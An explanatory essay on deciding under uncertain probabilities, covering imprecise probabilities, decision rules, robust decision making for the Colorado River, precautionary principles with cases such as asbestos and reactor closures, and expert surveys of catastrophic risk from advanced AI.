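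If experts' estimates range from 0.5% to 10%, every estimate supports buying the measure, and the official doesn't need to find out who is right. If they range from 0.01% to 10%, the decision depends on who is right. At 0.01%, the measure prevents an expected loss of only $50 million, which is $950 million less than it costs. At 10%, it prevents an expected loss of $50 billion, which is $49 billion more than it costs.

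The official also needs to ask how well the measure works. If it reduced the chance of the loss by a hundredth instead of a half, the break-even probability would rise from 0.2% to 10%.

### Ellsberg's urn

Many people treat a range of probabilities differently from a known probability. The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this in 1961 with an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion.

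People first choose whether to bet on red or blue. Many prefer red, which has a chance of exactly one third, while blue could have any chance from zero to two thirds. They then choose between betting on "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow". Many now prefer "blue or yellow", because its chance is exactly two thirds.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers to bet on red should think red is more likely than blue. They must then also think "red or yellow" is more likely than "blue or yellow", since yellow adds the same probability to each.

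One explanation is that people suspect a trick, because in real life anyone who offers a bet on a hidden mixture may have an advantage. That suspicion is sensible when dealing with a salesman, but not when the risk is an earthquake, because nobody sets the odds. The other explanation is that people reasonably prefer known odds, in which case a single probability leaves out something they care about. Some experiments have found the pattern to be rarer than economists usually assume.

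### Sets of probabilities

The statistician Peter Walley and others represent an opinion by a set of probabilities instead of one. The set is like a committee in which each member holds one of the probabilities and updates it in the usual way when new evidence arrives. For the $1 trillion loss, the set would run from 0.01% to 10%.

Someone who uses a set of probabilities can distinguish a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses from a coin nobody has tossed. They can put the probability of heads at 50% for the first coin and anywhere from 0% to 100% for the second, while someone who uses a single probability might say 50% for both. Defenders of single probabilities reply that they can also tell the coins apart, because one more toss would barely change their opinion of the first coin but would considerably change their opinion of the second. This is true, but it doesn't explain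 why someone would rather bet on the first coin.

Sets also help when analysts know how often each of two things fails but not how the failures are related. If each of two pumps fails once in 100 demands, the chance that both fail is between zero and one in 100.

A range can be wide because the evidence conflicts or because there is little of it, so its width alone does not show how much evidence there is. For example, two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave a jury with as wide a range as no witnesses at all.

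### Belief and plausibility

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed another way to represent ignorance, which keeps the evidence for an event separate from the evidence against it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends this method to people who estimate the risk from AI.

Lohn explains the idea with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief is the strength of the evidence that a star will come up, which is 1/6 because you know of one star. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against a star. Two sides are blank, so plausibility is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 between belief and plausibility represents ignorance about the three hidden sides. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

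An expert's opinion then consists of three numbers that add up to one: confidence that the event will happen, confidence that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

Combining the opinions of several experts is harder. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen, and assign the remaining 85% and 80% to it not happening. Multiplying their weights gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on safety. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

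| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Confidence that it won't happen | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Confidence that it won't happen | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Belief in a catastrophe varies tenfold even though neither expert's figures change. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming. The conversion back to a single probability is also weak, because Lohn divides the confidence that the event will happen by the total confidence either way. An expert with 15% confidence in a catastrophe, none against it and 85% ignorance would therefore be given a probability of 100%.

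The more useful part of the proposal is to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't. An official can then tell whether an expert who says 10% has good evidence on both sides or almost none.

### Averaging the experts

Whichever of these representations the official uses, they still need a rule for deciding whether to spend the $1 billion. The simplest rule is to average the experts' probabilities and compare the result with 0.2%.

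If one expert says 0.01% and another says 10%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean about 0.32%, so the measure is worth buying whichever mean is used. If nine experts say 0.01% and one says 10%, the arithmetic mean is about 1%, high enough to justify buying the measure, but the geometric mean is 0.02%, which is too low. The main objection to averaging is that the choice of mean can determine the decision without anyone noticing.

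The official can make that choice explicit by calculating how much weight the 10% estimate needs for the measure to be worth buying. With an arithmetic average, it needs more than about 1.9%. An official who thinks there is at least a 1 in 50 chance that the pessimist is right, and otherwise trusts the 0.01% estimate, should buy the measure.

Bayesians, who hold that a rational person has a single probability for any uncertain event, reply more generally that the official cannot decide without taking a position on the probability. Buying the measure makes sense only if the probability is above 0.2%, and refusing it makes sense only if the probability is lower. They say the official should therefore state that position so that others can criticise it.

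This argument is weaker than it seems. We can infer from the decision only whether the official acted as if the chance was above or below 0.2%, and someone can buy the measure without having any view on whether the chance is 1% or 9%. Being undecided is also different from thinking two options are exactly equal. If the price fell by $1 million, an official who had thought them equal would buy, but an undecided official might still be undecided.

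The Bayesian case is stronger when there are several decisions. Suppose the official refuses the $1 billion measure but pays $5 billion for another that halves the same risk. No probability can justify both choices, because the government has paid five times as much for the same benefit. Officials can catch such mistakes without a precise estimate of the risk by comparing the measures' break-even probabilities (0.2% and 1% here).

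### Preparing for the worst probability

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for people who have a set of probabilities. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected result under every probability in the set, then chooses the option whose worst expected result is best.

The rule fits the common choices in Ellsberg's problem. The lowest possible chance of winning is one third for red and zero for blue, so people bet on red. The lowest chance is two thirds for "blue or yellow" and one third for "red or yellow", so they bet on "blue or yellow".

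The worst-case probability of the $1 trillion loss is 10%. At that probability, the expected loss is $100 billion without the measure and $51 billion with it, including the measure's price, so the official buys it.

This is different from preparing for the worst outcome. The measure costs the government $1 billion and halves the chance of a $1 trillion loss. Because the loss could still happen, buying the measure makes the worst outcome $1 billion worse. An official who looked only at the worst outcome would therefore never pay for a measure that makes a disaster less likely without ruling it out.

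The usual objection to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is that the most pessimistic expert makes the decision. An official who followed it would pay up to $50 billion for the measure even if 99 experts said 0.01% and only one said 10%. Defenders reply that the set should include only probabilities that the evidence supports, so the official can exclude an estimate with no good argument for it. This is reasonable, but the decision then depends on which estimates the official excludes. Without the 10% estimate, an official following the same rule would refuse.

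### Minimising regret

Regret is the difference between the expected cost of the option someone chose and that of the best option. If the official buys the measure and the true probability is 0.01%, the regret is $950 million. If the official refuses it and the true probability is 10%, the regret is $49 billion. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, so an official who follows it buys the measure.

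All these rules can recommend the $1 billion measure, but they differ in how much more the official would be willing to pay:

| Rule | Highest price if one expert says 0.01% and one says 10% | Highest price if nine say 0.01% and one says 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| Geometric mean | $1.6 billion | $100 million |
| Worst probability | $50 billion | $50 billion |
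| Minimax regret | $25 billion | $25 billion |

Minimax regret takes needless spending more seriously than the worst-probability rule does, but it also ignores how many experts hold each view. Its best-known problem is that an option nobody will choose can change the decision. Suppose the measure costs $30 billion, and then someone proposes a second measure that costs $60 billion and removes the risk entirely. These are the expected costs and regrets, in billions of dollars:

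| Option | Cost if the chance is 0.01% | Cost if the chance is 10% | Largest regret before the proposal | Largest regret after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| $30 billion measure | 30.05 | 80 | 29.95 | 29.95 |
| $60 billion measure | 60 | 60 | – | 59.9 |

Proposing the new option changes the official's choice from doing nothing to buying the $30 billion measure, even though the new option ranks worst of the three by this rule.

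If the choice depends on which options are available, a lobbyist could get a measure approved by proposing a much more expensive one. A defender could say that the available options ought to matter, because after a disaster people will ask what the government could have done instead. That may describe how officials think, but regret is still more useful for comparing the sizes of the possible mistakes, such as $950 million against $49 billion, than as a rule to follow automatically.

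### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems in which people can't agree on the probabilities at all. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive, and that the method is meant to improve decisions instead. It has five steps:

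1. The people affected by the decision agree on their goals, the possible plans, the main uncertainties, and a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions under which each plan fails.
4. They compare the plans' costs and weaknesses.
5. They use the weaknesses to design better plans, often with warning signs that trigger further action, and repeat the test.

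The US government recently used this kind of analysis to choose new rules for the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. The current rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the dams, did not calculate the probability of a water shortage. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that scientists expect the river to get drier but don't agree on how likely any particular amount of drying is, so any percentage would have depended heavily on whose assumptions the agency used.

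Instead, the agency combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. It simulated each plan under the resulting 1,200 futures, from 2027 to 2060. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet, which is ten feet above the minimum level for generating electricity, in every month. A plan's robustness score was the share of futures in which it met the goal.

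The agency then used an algorithm to find the measure of river flow that best predicted failure. One plan, called Supply Driven, would probably miss the Lake Powell goal if flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year during a ten-year drought. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The average from 2012 to 2021, the worst decade on record, was 11.8 million, so the plan would probably fail if such a decade happened again. The agency could learn this without estimating the probability of such a drought.

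The robustness scores require more caution because they depend on which futures the analysts included. A plan that succeeds in 80% of those futures does not necessarily have an 80% chance of success. The agency used the scores mainly to rank the plans, but even the ranking could change if analysts added more dry futures, because that would favour plans with larger cuts. The 11.9 million threshold is less sensitive to the mix of futures, though it still relies on the simulation model.

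Even with the analysis, four years of talks had not produced a long-term agreement among the seven states on who should use less water, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). The agency also warned that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs. It proposed a ten-year framework that limits how much water it may release or withhold, with detailed rules that it would normally revise every two years.

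The government adopted the framework on 21 August 2026, weeks after both reservoirs hit record lows, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). For 2027 and 2028, Arizona, California and Nevada must together cut their use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year from the normal 7.5 million. The National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) reports that Nevada sued three days after the framework's adoption, arguing among other things that the government had not considered a reasonable range of alternatives.

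It is too early to say whether the new rules will work, but the method gave the agency a clear test of when each plan would fail. The method only partly explains the flexible design, since the agency chose a shorter framework largely because the states had not agreed on a longer one.

### When to wait for more information

A two-year rule lets the government learn how dry the river is becoming before making the next decision. Delay or research is worthwhile only if the results could change what the official does. When estimates of the probability of the $1 trillion loss run from 0.5% to 10%, the official should buy the $1 billion measure whichever estimate is right, so finding out which is right has no value for that decision.

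When the experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, research could prevent a mistake. If the official would otherwise buy, research can save at most $950 million, the amount wasted if the chance is really 0.01%. If the official would otherwise refuse, research could be worth up to $49 billion.

To decide whether to wait, the official has to compare this benefit with the harm from leaving people unprotected. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over ten years, and a year of research would reveal whether the total chance is 0.01% or 10%. Waiting a year then gives up a tenth of the measure's benefit. The table shows the expected net benefit of each choice, before subtracting the cost of the research.

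| Official's confidence that 10% is right | Buy now | Wait a year, then buy only if 10% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $24.0 billion | $22.0 billion |
| 10% | $4.0 billion | $4.4 billion |

In the first row, the official should buy immediately. In the second, waiting is better by about $350 million before the cost of the research, so the official should wait if the research costs less than that. The better choice changes at a confidence of about 16%. The calculation therefore requires weights that people who use a range are reluctant to give, although the official may only have to judge whether the weight is above or below 16%.

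Real research on a rare disaster is usually less conclusive than this. Weaker evidence is worth less, and a study that could not move the official's estimate across the 0.2% threshold would be worth nothing for this decision. An official who wants to delay should be able to name a result that would change the plan.

Sometimes the official can also split the measure into stages, paying for a cheap first stage now and the rest if researchers find a serious risk. This works best when the first stage gives some protection by itself or shortens the time needed to build the rest.

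## Precautionary principles

Officials may leave people in danger if they wait for better evidence, or waste public money if they act without it. Many governments have committed to a precautionary principle for such cases, often summarised as "better safe than sorry". At least three different claims share that name, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

### Three claims with one name

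The mildest precautionary principle is that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction. Governments endorsed it in 1992 in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. If damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The UN climate convention has a very similar sentence, and Canada put the Rio definition into its Environmental Protection Act, according to a committee hearing on openparliament.ca. This wording doesn't oblige anyone to act. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a polluter who takes no precautions still complies, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as the reason.

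A stronger claim is that an uncertain threat is itself a reason to act. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) goes that far, stating that if "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". The European Union's treaty bases environmental policy on the precautionary principle but doesn't define it, so the European Commission set out its own reading in *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). It extended the principle to human, animal and plant health, and accepted that uncertainty can justify action once scientists have identified a possible harm and evaluated the evidence as fully as they can. The action must be proportionate, consistent with similar measures and open to review, and officials must compare its costs and benefits with those of doing nothing. It could be a ban or a research project, and sometimes the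 right decision is not to act.

The third claim is that whoever proposes an activity, and not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists agreed to this in 1998 in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, named after the conference centre in Wisconsin where they met. The statement has no legal force, but many countries apply the same rule to products they presume to be dangerous, such as medicines and pesticides, which companies can't sell until they have shown them to be safe. The Commission accepted the rule for those products but refused to make it general.

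The United States has never officially adopted the precautionary principle, and one American official compared it to a unicorn. But Congress has required air-quality standards to include "an adequate margin of safety", which is hard to tell apart from precaution.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

In 2002, a European court had to decide how much evidence the second claim requires. Farmers were feeding pigs and poultry small doses of virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to make them grow faster. Danish scientists warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, and that a related group of antibiotics would then stop working for patients. Denmark did not yet use those antibiotics on patients, so nobody there was in immediate danger.

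The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought the Danish data did not justify a ban. It wanted figures on how much resistance moved from livestock to people before it would attempt a full risk assessment. Denmark then submitted new evidence of transfer from a study on live rats, which the committee dismissed as adding nothing. The EU still withdrew its authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in December 1998. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

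The judges ruled against Pfizer. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that they did not require a full risk assessment or conclusive proof that the risk was real, since waiting for the harm to appear would defeat the purpose of precaution. They also held that political bodies, rather than scientists, should decide how much risk is acceptable. But they ruled out any measure based on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". Officials who do not follow their scientific advisers' opinion must also give reasons of at least equal scientific quality.

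### A harm, some evidence and a response

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same structure in every version of the principle. Written as an argument, it has three premises:

1. If an activity threatens a harm at least as bad as H, and the evidence for the threat is at least as strong as E, then we should respond with R.
2. This activity threatens a harm at least as bad as H.
3. The evidence for the threat is at least as strong as E.

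It follows that we should respond with R. The argument is valid, so any dispute has to be about what people put in for H, E and R.

The Wingspread statement set the harm threshold at any threat to human health or the environment. Turner and Hartzell ask whether that includes a gardener using a little weedkiller. Protecting health can also conflict with protecting the environment, as when a genetically modified crop might feed hungry people but damage wild plants. A threshold such as "serious or irreversible" harm excludes the gardener's weedkiller but doesn't resolve the conflict between health and the environment.

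The evidence threshold is harder to set. If the slightest suspicion is enough, the principle applies to every activity, but if officials demand strong evidence, they can't use it in the uncertain cases it was meant for. There is good reason to set the threshold lower than the standard for publishing a scientific result. Scientists try above all to avoid announcing an effect that doesn't exist, because a false result misleads later research, but for a regulator, wrongly declaring a chemical safe may be the worse mistake. Toxicologists already allow for this by dividing a dose that seems acceptable in animals, usually by 100, to set a limit for people. They can use this rule until better data arrive without believing that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats.

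"Take precautions" could mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, or setting money aside to repair it. Turner and Hartzell considered requiring the most effective measure, but noted that someone who doesn't understand how the harm arises can't know which measure that is.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against the principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He objects to the strong version, which requires regulation of any possible risk even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Because regulation creates risks too, this version forbids the activity, the regulation and everything in between. Sunstein accepts spending money to guard against a small chance of disaster, as people do when they buy smoke alarms.

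Arsenic in drinking water is one of Sunstein's examples. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, more than 100 Americans a year might have been dying in the worst case under the old limit of 50 parts per billion. Even a stricter limit may carry risks, because it makes piped water more expensive and some households might switch to private wells that contain even more arsenic.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk at a time. They feel losses more than missed gains, so they notice the side effects of a new drug and overlook the patients who die without it. They assume that nature is benign, and they worry more about plane crashes, which come easily to mind, than about heat waves. These biases may well explain why people apply the principle badly, but they don't show that a version that made people look at the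 risks on both sides would fail.

Hardly anyone defends the version Sunstein attacks. Most versions require a serious threat, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Sunstein replies that weaker versions are trivial because no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions. Even if that is true, companies and governments have often demanded it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites a long record of cases in which there was some evidence of harm and opponents of regulation argued that nobody had proved it. Rio's wording would at least have ruled out that argument.

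### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to find a version of the precautionary principle that is neither trivial nor self-defeating. His version starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, maximin is far too cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, even if things are 99% likely to go well.

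Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, most of which come from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes
- people care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could end in something unacceptable
- the outcomes are realistic

These conditions avoid Sunstein's paralysis, because a precaution that might itself end in catastrophe guarantees no acceptable minimum. But few real decisions meet them. A measure that halves the chance of a $1 trillion loss doesn't, since the loss could still happen. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, adds that the conditions make the choice easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and costs almost nothing, nearly every decision rule recommends it, so such cases don't help with harder ones.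 Gardiner could answer that people do refuse precautions in cases like this, and that the dispute about climate change is largely about whether the conditions hold. This answer is a fair defence of the rule as a checklist, but officials would still have no rule for expensive precautions that only partly work.

### Steel's consistency test

Steel shows that a precautionary principle can recommend both for and against the same precaution, even with the popular repair of ignoring threats below some fixed level of evidence. This happens when both the threat and the precaution's side effects reach that level.

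Steel's own proposal begins with the Rio claim as a constraint on how officials decide, which excludes any rule that lets uncertainty delay them indefinitely. Officials then choose a harm condition, an evidence condition and a precaution, and apply two tests. The consistency test rules out any precaution that the same version of the principle would forbid. The efficiency test requires officials to choose the cheapest of the remaining precautions.

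Suppose a version of the precautionary principle is "if there is scientific evidence that a practice may permanently deprive doctors of a medicine, stop the practice". Using virginiamycin as a feed additive meets both conditions. Banning this use makes pigs grow more slowly, which costs money but doesn't deprive doctors of a medicine, so the ban is consistent. Forbidding vets to treat sick animals with the drug might also be consistent, but if ending its use for growth gives enough protection, the efficiency test favours the narrower ban.

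Almost any precaution passes the test if someone defines the harm narrowly enough. In this example the harm was the loss of a medicine, so a ban that left people short of food would also have passed. Steel criticises another philosopher, Per Sandin, for judging precautions only against the danger they are meant to prevent. The same criticism applies here unless officials describe the harm in general terms, such as deaths. But then both the activity and the precaution will often reach the evidence threshold. The test excludes both when that happens, and officials must either raise the threshold or compare how many deaths each would probably cause.

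### Far-fetched catastrophes

If a precautionary principle considers only the severity of a threat, anyone can block an option by imagining a catastrophe it might cause. Suppose a campaigner says that a new kind of phone mast will kill everyone on Earth. Nobody can prove that the chance is zero. The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a version of the principle under which decision-makers must discard any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome. They would have to reject the mast and every alternative to it, because nobody can prove that the alternatives carry no such risk.

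Manson compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. The standard objection is that a different god might punish people who believe out of self-interest. Likewise, another campaigner can say that the mast will carry the one warning that saves humanity. Ord and colleagues gave a similar answer about dropping a pencil. This kind of reply works only when there is no evidence for either story.

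Multiplying by a small probability gives limited protection against claims of extreme catastrophe. At one chance in a million, the first campaigner's story still implies 8,000 expected deaths, more than most hazards a regulator deals with cause. If an official lowers the probability to one in a billion, the expected deaths fall to eight, but the campaigner can raise the figure again by counting the trillions of people who might otherwise have lived in the future.

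An evidence threshold stops this because the campaigner must explain how the harm would happen. The philosopher David Resnik would count a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a known mechanism, a precedent or a close analogy. The phone mast fails this test, but virginiamycin passes because scientists had evidence that bacteria become resistant and that resistance can move from animals to people.

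Resnik says that such a threshold does not reintroduce probability, because a threat can be plausible while its chance of happening is close to nil. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges took a similar view in a dispute over growth hormones, holding that a risk assessment need not be quantitative or establish a minimum degree of risk. But the judges in the Pfizer case said that the purpose of a risk assessment is to assess the "degree of probability" of harm as well as its seriousness.

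The Pfizer judges seem closer to the truth. Physicists understand how an asteroid could destroy London tomorrow, but officials would not evacuate the city without a reason to think one was coming. A threat's plausibility can justify investigating it or taking a cheap precaution. Before taking an expensive one, officials have to judge whether the chance of harm is above the break-even probability. They may not need a precise number, but they are still judging probability, much as reactor designers did when they listed "credible" accidents.

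### The burden of proof

Defenders of the Wingspread rule want companies to prove their products safe to some agreed standard. Critics often assume that the rule requires proof of complete safety, which is impossible. The standard matters more than who has to meet it. A company that gives a chemical to 300 animals and sees no harm has shown, by the rule of three, only that the risk at that dose is probably below 1%. If the law demands evidence that the risk is below one in a million, the company needs about three million animals, and the rule amounts to a ban. Aircraft manufacturers must prove that they meet a far stricter target, but they can do so only because regulators accept calculations and engineering rules in place of tests.

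The best argument for putting the burden of proof on companies is that a maker has to pay for research if its product is illegal until shown to be safe. When a product is legal until someone proves it harmful, its maker has a reason not to look for harm. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden. A regulator who wants to restrict a product would need some evidence of serious harm, and the company would have to supply information about the product. This looks sensible for products already on the market, since it gives companies a reason to test them without letting a mere accusation remove a useful product.

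### Asbestos

Sunstein accepts that governments reacted too slowly to asbestos, a fireproof mineral whose fibres scar the lungs and cause cancer. *Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001) recounts its history. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths among workers at one textile factory. A British government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers examined, and dust controls followed. Researchers established the link with lung cancer in 1955, and around 1960 connected asbestos with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, even in people who had only lived near the mines. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999.

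Julian Peto and colleagues estimated in 1999 that mesothelioma would kill about 250,000 men in Western Europe over the next 35 years. They used death records to work out how the risk varied with age and year of birth, then projected deaths as each generation aged. The disease usually takes decades to appear, so most of these men had already breathed in asbestos fibres. A Dutch estimate in the agency's report comes closer to measuring the harm caused by delay. In 1965, the link between asbestos and mesothelioma was plausible but unproven. If the Netherlands had banned asbestos then instead of in 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer victims than the 53,000 or so expected.

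Uncertainty explains only part of the delay in regulating asbestos. After 1930 nobody could reasonably doubt that asbestos dust destroyed lungs, so governments were failing to act on a known harm. The European Environment Agency also chose cases for Late Lessons from Early Warnings (2001) in which the warnings had proved right, so they can't show how often warnings are wrong. The second volume, in 2013, examined 88 supposed false alarms and found that only four had led to needless regulation. The low count is reassuring, though it depends on how the reviewers classified threats that scientists still disputed.

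### Reactor closures after Fukushima

Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months of the 2011 accident in Japan and closed the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year. They used hourly records from power plants to train a model that predicted how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. The economists then estimated the additional air pollution and used published research on how pollution affects death rates. The total is therefore a calculation, and nobody can identify the individual victims. (The working paper put the overall cost at $12 billion a year, and the version published in 2022 lowered it to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still mostly from deaths.)

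A rough comparison is possible with the accident record. Suppose the eight reactors were as dangerous as the average reactor of the past, with one core-damage accident in about 2,000 reactor-years. Together they would have one every 250 years. To save as many lives as the pollution cost, the closures would have had to prevent accidents that killed an average of

1,100 × 250 = 275,000 people

UN agencies and others estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, and higher estimates for all of Europe are in the tens of thousands. Accidents also force people from their homes and contaminate land, which this comparison leaves out. Still, the closures very probably caused more deaths than they prevented. They also fail Steel's test if the harm considered is deaths, because the evidence that coal smoke kills people was much stronger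 than the evidence that a German reactor would. Germany could have avoided much of this harm by closing coal plants first.

Japan's reactor closures may have caused deaths by raising electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power, and that people there used less electricity. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014, based on how deaths in cold weather changed as prices rose. Japan had a stronger case for closing its reactors than Germany did, since three had just melted down and others faced similar earthquakes and tsunamis. A temporary shutdown for inspection was easy to justify, but by 2014 officials had much less reason to keep every reactor closed without taking the deaths from cold into account.

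## Expert estimates of catastrophe from advanced AI

Advanced AI has never killed a large share of humanity, so researchers have no past cases from which to estimate the chance that it will. They have instead asked AI specialists and practised forecasters for estimates, and many people in the field have volunteered their own, often called P(doom). Published estimates range from nearly zero to 99.99%. They differ partly because people disagree and partly because people were answering different questions.

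### The tournament of 2022 and the survey of 2023

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and specialists in several risks, including about 30 in AI. For months they recorded their estimates and reasons and tried to persuade each other, and the organisers paid those who succeeded. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the other forecasters' answers.

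The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups thought it more likely that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, with medians of 12% for the experts and 2.1% for the superforecasters.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those it invited. It asked for the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or to a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. The encyclopedia article *P(doom)* gives the mean answer as about 14%. The mean was higher than the median of 5% because a minority gave very high answers.

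### If progress is slow, and if it is rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026, which again asked about AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. This time the experts answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

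| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts estimated that rapid progress makes the catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and about twelve times as likely by 2030, mainly because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

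Events since the survey look much more like the rapid scenario than the slow one, at least for work done on a computer. In an earlier description of the rapid scenario, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had solved one in 88 hours. Few people who expected this so soon would have given only 60%, though this doesn't make 60% a bad forecast, since the event happened.

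The rapid scenario has not fully arrived, though. AI can't yet match the best people at physical work, and expert reviewers recently rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote on open-ended research tasks (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). The scenarios also describe 2030, which leaves four years for progress to speed up or stall. Still, "a capable assistant" is already a poor description of a system that solves famous open problems, so the medians of 1%, 5% and 10% are a better guide than the other set to what these experts would say today.

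AI systems now make some of these forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems estimated the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These estimates are close to the human experts' but only weakly confirm them, because the systems have presumably learned from what human forecasters wrote.

### A much lower bar for catastrophe

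*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reported far more alarming estimates. In a Delphi study with three rounds of anonymous answers, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years.

Assuming companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. "Dangerous capabilities", such as deception and weapons design, had the highest average, at 21.5%. With reasonable and affordable precautions, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

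This study defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A tenth of humanity is about 800 times the death threshold. The financial threshold is even lower, since treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths values each life at $100,000. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a comment about a lower level of the scale: if AI put 200 graphic designers on $50,000 out of work for a year, the damage would exceed $1 million, even if the rest of society gained. By the same reasoning, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which the study would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

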